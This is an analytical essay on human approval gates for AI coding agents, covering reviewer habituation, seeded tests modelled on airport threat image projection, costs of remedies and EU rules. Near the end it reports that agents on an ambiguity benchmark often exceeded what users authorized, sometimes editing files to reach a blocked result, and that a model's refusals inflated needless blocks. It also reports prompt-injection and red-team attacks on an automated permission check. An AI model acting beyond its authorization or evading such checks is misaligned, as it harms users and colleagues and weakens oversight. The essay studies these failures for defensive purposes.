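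They regard the 22% fall in comments as a sign that reviewers were inspecting the code less closely, but it is not independent evidence of inattention, because reviewers usually have less to say about code they approve. That could also explain why reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most. If approvals never came with comments on specific lines, and every other review had 1.4 of them on average throughout, the shift towards approval would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81 without any change in how people read. This probably overstates the effect, since the real average for approvals is surely above zero.

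The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second. This is consistent with a growing backlog, which would give reviewers a reason to hurry. Most of that time is waiting, however, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

### Habituation or justified trust

These results could reflect habituation, where reviewers stop looking closely and approve code they would once have sent back. They could also reflect justified trust, where reviewers approve more code because the agents write better code. The makers of the agents in Yu's study updated them during 2025, so improvement is plausible.

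The equation for the share of requests refused shows why approval rates alone can't distinguish better code from worse reviewing. The share refused fell from 29% to 12%, excluding reviews without a verdict and counting requests for changes as refusals. If reviewers at first caught 80% of bad pull requests and wrongly sent back 5% of good ones, just under a third of the pull requests must have been bad. The fall to 12% could then mean that reviewers stayed exactly as accurate and the share of bad pull requests dropped to about 9%. It could also mean that the code stayed the same and the share of bad pull requests that reviewers caught dropped from 80% to about 26%.

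To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to measure the quality of the code at each stage, for example by having experts re-review a sample without knowing its date or by counting the faults that surfaced later. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measure, but they favor habituation, arguing that reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. However, a sensible reviewer might spend less time inspecting if the share of bad code fell from about a third to 9%, because each minute of inspection would find less than a third as many faults.

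The comparison with human code also doesn't show whether reviewers became habituated to agents' pull requests or learned that agents had improved, since either effect could be specific to agents. People who reviewed code from more than one agent generally became more approving of each, so a single product's improvement is unlikely to explain the trend. But several products were improving at once, which could explain it.

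Anthropic's own data on experienced users fit growing trust somewhat better than fading attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. People who had merely stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. Experienced users seem instead to have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, though frequent interruptions don't show that they catch the actions that matter. Users who had bad experiences may also have quit before becoming experienced.

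Planting an error avoids part of the difficulty, because the researcher knows that the action is bad. So the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test can't be the result of better commands. If the comparison between early and late testers was fair, the hit rate did decline. But testers who had just seen 50 harmless requests had some reason to trust the fifty-first, so the test can't show that their inattention was unreasonable.

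Whether it is reasonable to stop reading requests before approving them depends on the remaining risk. If a bad action causes a $2,000 loss and one action in 10,000 is bad, a perfect review prevents 20 cents of damage on average, less than the $1 of time it takes. If one in 100 is bad, the review prevents $20 on average, and a reviewer who has stopped reading loses nearly all of that benefit. An agent's good record helps to estimate the risk of ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will behave after reading a web page in which an attacker has planted instructions, because the earlier requests may never have included such a page.

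## Measuring the decline at a particular gate

Anthropic's test gives two points on an accuracy curve, but anyone evaluating a particular gate needs the curve for that gate's reviewers. The gate's log already records how long each review takes. The hit rate is harder to measure because the log records which requests reviewers refused, but not which they should have refused.

Seeded tests avoid this problem because the team knows the right answer to each test item. The team plants harmless items that look bad among the ordinary requests and counts how many the reviewers refuse.

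### Setting up the test

Before writing any seeds, the team has to agree on what counts as a bad action. Several people should independently label the same sample of past requests, knowing both what each prompt said and what the action did. They will disagree, as language models did when Turan had them play reviewers. The pragmatic one called 87 of 125 actions safe, and the cautious one called only 45 safe. A person who shared the pragmatic view would look careless if scored against the cautious labels. Seeds are therefore best built from cases that every labeler calls bad, although these are probably easier to catch than the average real bad action.

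Real incidents make good templates for seeds. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user wanted read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The third would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. A set of seeds needs this variety because a reviewer who spots destructive deletions may still miss a leak.

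Each seed should also have a harmless twin. *Shall We Approve?*, by Wu and colleagues, pairs dangerous tasks with safe ones that use the same request and command, such as `make clean && make`, and differ only in the command's effect in the workspace. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both versions. At a human gate, the twins can be used to measure the false refusal rate on requests that look alarming. That rate should be well above zero, which makes d′ and the criterion much easier to estimate than they are from routine commands.

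But a seed can't measure attention if it looks identical to its twin on every screen the reviewer can open, because even a perfectly alert reviewer would have to guess. The difference should be somewhere the reviewer could reasonably find it.

The safest way to insert a seed is to change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. If the reviewer refuses it, the system should reveal that the request was a test and then show the real one. Otherwise the reviewer may spend half an hour investigating a command that no agent proposed.

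Seeds should appear at random times. One simple method is to give every request the same small chance, say 1%, of becoming a seed, and to leave some randomly chosen days without any. If a seed always came at 3 p.m., reviewers would learn when to concentrate, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a long session from the effect of the afternoon.

For every request, seeded or not, the log should record:

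- the reviewer, the answer and the response time
- the number of requests and minutes since the reviewer's last break
- the number of requests that day, and how many were waiting
- the number of requests the reviewer has answered since starting the job
- the type and length of the request

Requests and minutes rise together during a session, so only sessions with different paces can show which of them matters.

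### How airports do it

Airports have run seeded tests for decades under the name threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea back further, to a suggestion about radar monitors and industrial inspection that Broadbent mentioned in 1964.

The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff search the bag.

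In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on projections was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. Projection hit rates therefore measure something relevant to detecting real threats.

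Projected items overstate the hit rate, though. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who detects 90% of projections should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats. Hit rates on projections are more reliable for comparing people or periods than for estimating the share of real threats that screeners detect.

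Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because hit rates on projections rose over the four years and the data can't show whether screeners became more skilled or recognized images they had seen before. If a gate reused 20 seeds for a year, reviewers' growing familiarity with them could likewise hide a decline in attention.

CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes a study of projected threats at working airport checkpoints in which performance fell after ten minutes of a session when the workload was high.

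### How many seeds it takes

To compare an early part of the session with a late one, the team needs enough seeds in each. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true hit rates in the two bins. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds in each bin is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For hit rates of 17% and 5%, this gives 103, and a slightly more exact version gives about 105. The table applies the more exact version to falls from earlier studies.

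| Fall in hit rate | Where it occurred | Seeds needed in each bin |
|---|---|---|
| 87% to 64% | Students seeing app warnings for three weeks | 54 |
| 17% to 5% | Anthropic's paid testers | 105 |
| 78% to 66% | Mammogram readings used to test FALCON | 219 |
| 88.6% to 82.4% | Norwegian screening, 10th to 300th case | 505 |

The middle two rows both show a fall of 12 points, but the second of them needs twice as many seeds because a hit rate near 70% varies more by chance than one near 10%.

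Suppose ten reviewers each answer 100 requests a day, and seeds make up 1% of requests on half the days. The team then sees an average of about five seeds a day, so it needs 42 working days to collect 210. Three reviewers would need 140 working days, and the agent will probably have changed by then.

The formula treats seeds as independent. If each reviewer contributes equally to both bins, lasting differences between reviewers largely cancel out. But 210 seeds from three reviewers are weak evidence of how a fourth would perform.

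A small team can learn something useful from far fewer seeds if it measures only the overall hit rate, which is easier than measuring a decline. If reviewers catch three of 20 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 3% to 38%. That is enough to reject an estimate of the price of review that assumes reviewers catch 90%. If they catch 30 of 30, the hit rate on such seeds is very likely above 90%. To measure a decline with 20 seeds in each bin, the team could reliably detect only a very large drop, such as from about 90% to 50%. A fall from 17% to 5% would mean catching about three seeds in the earlier bin and one in the later bin, a difference that could easily be luck.

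Twenty seeds per reviewer are also too few to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person tested, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 projections. Their formula for other test lengths gives a reliability of only about 0.3 for 20 projections. Unless reviewers at a gate differ more than those screeners did, a ranking based on 20 seeds each would mostly reflect chance.

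### From bins to a curve

The first step is to divide the positions in a session into a few bins and plot the hit rate in each, with its confidence interval. This doesn't require assuming a shape for the decline, so the plot can show an early drop or a sudden collapse that a smooth curve would hide. The bins have to be wide because rare targets can't show how performance changes from moment to moment, as Skinner and Giesbrecht point out about laboratory tasks.

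The next step is to fit a curve. A common choice is logistic regression, which keeps the predicted hit rate between 0 and 100%:

log[h / (1 − h)] = a + b·k + c·n + d·m.

Here k is the number of requests since the last break, n is the total number that day, and m is the number the reviewer has answered since starting the job. A negative b means accuracy falls within a session, and a negative d means it falls over weeks or months. A negative c means accuracy is lower throughout busy days, even on the first request. The coefficient c matters most for the price because it measures how each extra request affects accuracy on all the others that day.

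Busy days may differ from quiet ones in more than volume. They may, for example, come just before a release. To isolate the effect of volume, the team could choose days at random and send some low-risk requests to an automated check on those days. The lighter load would then be the only systematic difference between those days and the rest.

A rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each coefficient. Catching 17% of 105 seeds and 5% of another 105 gives only about 23 hits, enough for two coefficients at most. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each code reviewer and had to drop the 52 people who had never approved anything and the five who always had. With a handful of seeds per person, many reviewers at a gate would have caught none. One model with a shared slope and a different starting level for each person makes better use of the data, provided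 it pulls extreme individual estimates towards the average.

The shape of the curve is harder to establish than the decline itself. Suppose the hit rate is 17% around the 10th request and 5% around the 70th (these positions are invented, since Anthropic published none). A logistic curve through those points gives 9.4% at the 40th request. If the hit rate stayed level until the 50th request and then dropped sharply, it would still be 17% at the 40th. Distinguishing 9.4% from 17% would take about 310 seeds in each bin, three times as many as detecting the decline.

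The fitted curve then goes into the price formula. If only position matters, the logistic curve above gives an average hit rate of about 11% over 70 requests, six points higher than the rate on the last request. With p·L at $20, the accuracy cost of the 70th review is about $1.25.

### Results that mislead

Seeds often look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample drawn from 600 projected images. They saw technical flaws in 24%, implausible scenes in 26%, and at least one of the two in 34%. Some bombs seemed to float at an angle above neatly packed belongings. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

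At a gate, a seed might stand out because it names a server the project doesn't use or contains a command unrelated to the agent's last step. The team can check for this by mixing seeds with real requests and asking people who know the project to pick out the fakes. If they do clearly better than chance, the measured hit rate is probably too high. Very obvious seeds can also hide a decline, because a tired reviewer may still catch them.

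Seeding a gate with known bad requests can improve the attention it is meant to measure. If one real request in 1,000 is bad, making 1% of requests seeds raises the share that look bad about elevenfold, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Airports want this effect, but it means that a hit rate measured with seeds doesn't apply to the same gate without them. The effect would show up as a higher hit rate in randomly chosen weeks with more seeds, or as an improvement after each reviewer's first seed. The first seed gives the cleanest measurement, but each reviewer has only one, so a team of ten provides just ten measurements.

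Feedback may also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system says it contains no projection. A programmer who refuses a real bad action, and so sees no message saying it was a test, might likewise conclude that the refusal was a mistake.

Hit rates can also appear to decline because the reviewers who work long sessions differ from those who stop early. Suppose 60% of reviewers catch 25% of bad actions and stop after 30 requests, while the other 40% click quickly, catch 5% and continue past 50. The early hit rate is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%, and the late one is 5%. These rates match the figures from Anthropic's test, although no reviewer gets worse. One way to test this explanation is to compare early and late seeds only among sessions that passed 50 requests. In this example, both rates would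 be 5%.

Harder requests may arrive late, for instance if an agent does its routine edits first and its deployment last. Assigning each seed to a random position prevents this for the seeds, though a difficult context can still make the same seed harder to judge. A fresh reviewer or an automated check can score the same items without knowing their position. If that hit rate also falls for late items, the difficulty of the items explains at least part of the decline.

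### Poor substitutes for accuracy

Figures already in the log take less work than seeds, but they are poor substitutes. The study of code reviews on GitHub showed that neither the approval rate nor the number of comments can distinguish a better agent from a worse reviewer. Shorter reading times don't necessarily mean worse review either, since reading time fell by a quarter among English mammogram readers with no clear drop in cancers found. Reading time can show that a script went unread, as when a reviewer spends two seconds on 40 lines, but it can't confirm that a reviewer who spent two minutes understood the script.

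Reviewers' confidence is no better, as the experiment with silent defects showed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the programmers' misplaced confidence to running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports, and developers who use agents most may have both more exposure to incidents and more prompts to click through. Still, a team can't infer the hit rate at its gate from how well its members review code or how much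 they know about the risks.

### A second look at approved actions

Seeds show how reviewers handle invented errors. To check whether they handle real errors similarly, a second reviewer should examine a random sample of the actions the first reviewer approved, along with the refusals.

Suppose reviewers refuse 100 of 10,000 requests, and a second review confirms that 40 of those were bad. The second review also checks a random 500 of the 9,900 approvals and finds three more bad actions. That suggests about 59 bad actions among all the approvals, so the reviewers caught 40 of about 99, a hit rate of about 40%. With only three errors in the sample, the hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 77%. That range is too wide to trace a decline, but if the seeds had given a hit rate of 90%, it would still be strong evidence that the seeds were too easy.

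The second reviewer needs more time and information than the first, including what the action did. They should not know the first decision, since knowing that a colleague approved something gives them a reason to agree. Mixing refused requests with approved ones helps to hide that decision. The second reviewer will still miss some errors, so this method tends to overestimate the gate's hit rate. If they found only half of the bad approvals, the true hit rate in the example would be about 25%.

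Sampling risky types of action more heavily makes better use of the second reviewer's time, as long as the analysis then weights each type by its actual share of all actions.

### Evidence to ask for

Someone who has to judge a gate from outside, such as a customer, an auditor or a manager, could ask for:

- the definition of a bad action, with examples and the rate of agreement between labelers
- the hit rate on seeds and the false refusal rate on their twins, each with the number of items behind it
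- the same rates early and late in a session, and how the team chose the seeds' positions
- the usual and the highest number of requests per reviewer per day
- the results of second reviews of approved actions
- the share of the agent's actions that reach a person at all
- the date of the test, and what has changed in the agent or the prompt since

The share of agent activity that reaches a person can be tiny. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, and people review about 50. This is review after the fact rather than an approval gate, but in both cases even perfect reviewers miss problems in whatever doesn't reach them.

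Even without seeded tests, a gate's refusal rate can show that the gate is very bad. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Reviewers can't catch more bad actions than they refuse, so the hit rate is at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate of bad actions. If second reviews put the base rate at 1% and reviewers refuse one request in 1,000, they catch at most a tenth of the bad ones.

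Results also go out of date. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes that a claim about an agent's reliability should lapse after a fixed period or when the model, its tools or its access rights change materially. It also proposes rejecting a claim that people control the agent if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance. That is a sensible minimum, but a log without suspiciously fast answers doesn't prove that the answers were right.

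### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than this list. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

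Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. Reviewers at a gate with trained staff, clear explanations and a stop button could still approve 95% of bad actions. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as effective oversight, but a measured accuracy curve would be direct evidence either way. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be difficult to enforce, and that the law, by focusing on AI providers, does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. The evidence on approval prompts supports the second point, since reviewers' workload and the rarity of bad actions depend largely on how an organization uses the system.

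These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it asks for permission, so many approval gates will fall outside Article 14. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the article and could use them to specify what evidence of effective oversight it expects.

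## Comparing remedies by what they cost and catch

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, and on average one of them is bad. A bad action that runs costs $10,000, and each review takes a minute, worth $1. The reviewer catches 17% of bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Both rates come from Anthropic's paid testers, but the drop after the 50th request is an assumption, because Anthropic published only an early rate and a late one.

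If the bad action is equally likely to come at any point in the session, a person who reviews everything catches 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11% of bad actions, or 0.11 per session. That saves $1,100 and costs $100 of the reviewer's time.

If a filter lets 80 requests run and sends the reviewer only the other 20, which hold 80% of the risk, the reviewer never gets tired enough for the hit rate to drop. They catch 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136 bad actions, almost a quarter more than without the filter, while doing a fifth of the reviews.

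Someone who counted only minutes would reject this filter. They would assume a hit rate of 17% throughout, so full review would seem to catch 0.17 bad actions and be worth $1,600, more than the $1,340 with the filter. Full review is actually worth $1,000.

The filter's advantage depends on both assumptions. Full review would catch at least as many bad actions if the hit rate did not drop until after the 72nd request. It would also catch more than the filter if the 20 requests the filter selects held less than 65% of the risk.

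The next table varies the loss and the base rate.

| Loss from a bad action | Bad actions per 100 requests | Net value of reviewing everything | Net value with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | $10,900 | $13,580 |
| $10,000 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,340 |
| $1,000 | 1 | $10 | $116 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | $10 | $116 |
| $10,000 | 0.01 | −$89 | −$6 |

The filter does better in every row because it catches more and costs less. Whether any review is worth doing depends on the loss multiplied by the base rate. The last two rows probably overstate the value of review, since they use the same hit rates even though people miss more targets when targets are rarer.

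### What each change to human review could gain

The table estimates the cost of other remedies for the same session. The evidence on most of them is too thin for a single figure, so the table gives a poor outcome and a good one. It leaves out setup costs, delays and needless refusals.

| Remedy | Assumption | Reviewers' time | Bad actions caught | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | None added | $100 | 0.11 | $1,000 |
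| Filter | The 20 requests hold 20% or 80% of the risk | $20 | 0.034 or 0.136 | $320 or $1,340 |
| Approve five plans instead of each step | Plans reveal 39% of errors, and the reviewer catches 17% or 50% of those | $25 | 0.066 or 0.195 | $638 or $1,925 |
| Limit of 50 requests per person | The rest run unreviewed or go to a fresh reviewer | $50 or $100 | 0.085 or 0.17 | $800 or $1,600 |
| Ten-minute break after 50 requests | No recovery or full recovery | $110 | 0.11 or 0.17 | $990 or $1,590 |
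| Feedback from two seeded tests | The hit rate still falls or stays at 17% | $102 | 0.11 or 0.17 | $998 or $1,598 |
| Second reviewer for everything | Both miss the same actions or their misses are independent | $200 | 0.11 or 0.204 | $900 or $1,840 |

Even the good outcomes leave about four-fifths of bad actions uncaught. The reviewer starts with a hit rate of 17%, so a remedy that only prevents the decline can't raise it above that.

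### Filters and plan approval

Removing low-value drug alerts has sometimes been associated with better prescribing, but in Yan's experiment, cutting the requests by almost half didn't help people catch more. A filter at an approval gate is therefore useful mainly if it sends the right requests to a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype, built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. The article doesn't report how much of the risk was in the other 10%. A team can estimate this for its own filter by checking a random sample of the actions that ran without review.

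Reviewers usually lose a filter's benefit by filling the time it saves with more requests. If the reviewer in the example used the spare 80 minutes to supervise four more agents, they would again review 100 requests per session. Their average hit rate would drop to 11%, and they would catch 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 bad actions per agent, fewer than with no filter.

Something similar happened in cervical screening, where technicians look for abnormal cells on slides. An imaging system can direct them to the 22 most suspicious areas of each slide, and US regulators at first allowed technicians who used it to read up to 200 slides a day, twice the usual maximum. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) point out that the supporting trial got its highest average, 230 slides a day, by extrapolating to eight hours the rate of someone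 who had screened for only 4.5 hours a day. A literature review presented by ASC (2012), a cytology task force, found that the system consistently improved detection of serious abnormalities at 60–103 slides a day, but that workloads above 100 could reduce detection.

Approving a whole plan instead of each step also reduces the number of decisions, and users seem more willing to object to plans. But reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs to the point where the error entered. In 37 runs (39%), the error entered while the agent was setting the scope or deciding what to do, in 34 while it was carrying out an action, and in 24 later still. Agents also revise their plans partway through, so reviewing only the first plan may catch fewer than 39% of errors. A language model annotated the runs, most of which involved teams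 of agents answering research questions, so the share could be quite different for coding.

With 39% of errors visible, a reviewer would have to catch about 35% of those to match the filter. Nobody has measured how often reviewers catch bad plans. Reviewers typically fail by trusting the plan after they approve it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

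### Limits on volume and viewing time

Baggage screening and cervical screening both have legal limits on how much one person may review. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits people who screen hold baggage by X-ray to 20 minutes of reviewing images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The same limit applies to cabin baggage, and the amendments in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) left both limits unchanged.

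*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an airport security expert's belief that regulators took the 20-minute figure from vigilance experiments. The figure doesn't come from research on X-ray images. The paper's own field study of baggage screeners found a decline only under heavy load. It also describes an analysis of airport data by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At a slower pace it stayed level.

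Buser and colleagues suggest allowing sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, the point at which their screeners said the work became difficult. Heavy load affected only 15% of the images, so preventing it would have raised the overall hit rate only slightly. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. Choosing and training reviewers may therefore matter more than session length. However, these screeners could stop early when they felt tired, which would hide some of the decline.

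Cervical screening limits the number of slides a technician may read in a day. The US rule, quoted by the American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012), allows 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories to treat this maximum as a target. A supervisor must also set each technician's personal limit based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and 25–50 in Italy. This range suggests that the evidence doesn't point to one safe number. According to CAP Today, even 100 is too high for most technicians who use imaging systems.

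Elsheikh and colleagues tested the effect of faster screening by having three technicians screen 9,667 slides over eight weeks. The technicians worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three, and tried to go about 15% faster still for the last two weeks.

| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
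| Slides read in full, beyond the 22 areas | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Known abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The technicians later said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them read the whole slide. They stopped asking colleagues about difficult cases because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

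The rise in misses is based on 11 and 21 slides and could be due to chance, but the fall in abnormal reports is harder to attribute to chance. Each technician still found slightly more abnormal slides per day at the faster pace, because volume rose by 35% while the share reported as abnormal fell by only about 20%. The slower pace is better for patients if someone else reads the remaining slides, which a laboratory can arrange.

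The same condition decides whether a limit works at an approval gate. If the last 50 requests in the example run unreviewed, the gate loses $200, because even a tired reviewer prevents $5 of losses for each $1 of time. If the requests go to a fresh reviewer, the gate gains $600. The agent can also wait until the next session, which protects accuracy but delays the work. A limit also gives some protection against anyone who sends many requests to wear reviewers down.

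### Breaks, feedback and a second reviewer

A break has to improve review only slightly to pay for itself. If a bad action costs $10,000, a ten-minute break that costs $10 breaks even when it raises the hit rate on the next 50 requests by 0.2 percentage points. If a bad action costs $1,000, the hit rate has to rise by two points.

Breaks may not achieve even that. Mackworth's watchers recovered fully after half an hour of rest, but breaks have done less for people who inspect images. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes made no difference to professional screeners' performance during an hour of simulated baggage screening. Performance didn't fall without breaks either, so there was little for a break to restore, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress. Another experiment, with novices, found no difference between fixed breaks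 and breaks taken at will. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* calls the research on how long people can work without a break apparently contradictory, and suggests that differences between jobs may explain the contradictions.

A break won't help if reviewers approve requests without reading them because the requests have been useless for months, or because the reviewers were careless from the start. Rotating reviewers has the same limits, and each new reviewer must also find out what the agent has been doing. If that takes ten minutes, it uses as much reviewer time as the break.

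There is better evidence for feedback, which slowed the decline in a monitoring experiment and may have helped programmers catch more defects. Two seeded tests per session would cost about $2 of the reviewer's time. Even if they prevented only half of the fall in the hit rate, leaving the late rate at 11%, the gate would catch 0.14 bad actions and be worth about $1,300.

The usual problem with this kind of feedback is that reviewers learn to recognize the seeds, but it can also make them refuse too readily. If each needless refusal costs $50, six extra ones per session would cancel the $300 gain.

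Unlike a break, a second reviewer can raise the hit rate above that of one fresh reviewer. Two people whose misses are independent catch 1 − 0.83² = 31% of bad actions early in the session and 1 − 0.95² = 10% later. But people tend to miss the same things. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that rereading a cervical slide catches only 30% of the abnormalities the first technician missed. On that estimate, the first technicians caught roughly nine in ten abnormalities at their usual pace, so the slides they missed were much harder than average.

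Two reviewers' misses are more likely to be independent when they come from inattention than when a command looks harmless to everyone, since two people are unlikely to skip exactly the same prompts. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also check may pay less attention. The cost of a second reviewer is easier to justify after a filter. Two independent reviewers who each saw only the 20 filtered requests would catch 0.25 bad actions for $40, a net value of about $2,450.

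### An automated check with and without a person

In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people saw, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. At that rate, it would catch 0.89 bad actions in the example and save $8,900, far more than any change to human review would. It needs a little extra computing per action.

Having a person review everything the check allows would gain very little. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%. In the example, the person would catch another 0.0057 bad actions, worth $57, but reviewing the 99 requests would take about $99 of their time.

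| | Bad actions caught | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, reviewing everything | 0.11 | $1,000 |
| Check alone | 0.89 | $8,900 |
| Check, then a person reviewing everything it allows | 0.896 | $8,860 |

The person would start to pay for themselves if each bad action cost about $17,000. That threshold is uncertain because, with only six catches, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, the person would be worth having even if each bad action cost $10,000.

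People can also review the actions the check blocks. Anthropic says that Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This works only if the check rarely blocks good actions. Otherwise, the user will soon be answering prompts again.

Anthropic also hired outside groups to attack the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the check against those that succeeded. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

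Another company, Trajectory Labs, attacked each of three Claude models 720 times by planting malicious instructions in material the agent would read. No attack succeeded with the check running, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how Claude Code's check handles requests that don't make clear which objects the agent may change. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up files. A typical bad action also affects something belonging to a colleague.

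The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. The check failed to stop 81% of those 142, partly because it didn't evaluate edits to files inside the project, which made up 37% of all 253 actions. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often edited a file to get the same result.

But even among the 160 actions that the check evaluated, it blocked 30% of the unauthorized ones and 32% of the authorized ones. Its d′ was therefore about zero, meaning that it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of action on these requests.

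Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous requests, and they don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's lower figures from ordinary use. A gate's hit rate depends on how many of the bad actions that reach it come from such requests. In a session where all of them did, the check alone would catch an average of 0.19 bad actions and save $1,900.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to find out why checks fail. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In 132 of them, the rule the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or in the results the agent had received. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only the user's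 own.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had each check judge the same actions again.

| Product | Unauthorized actions missed: before | After | Authorized actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a more powerful model didn't help in the same way. It reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to give any verdict in the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

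Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an unauthorized action. Writing that sentence costs $5 if it takes five minutes. In a session where every bad action is of this ambiguous kind, the improvement in Claude Code's check alone would be worth about $5,900.

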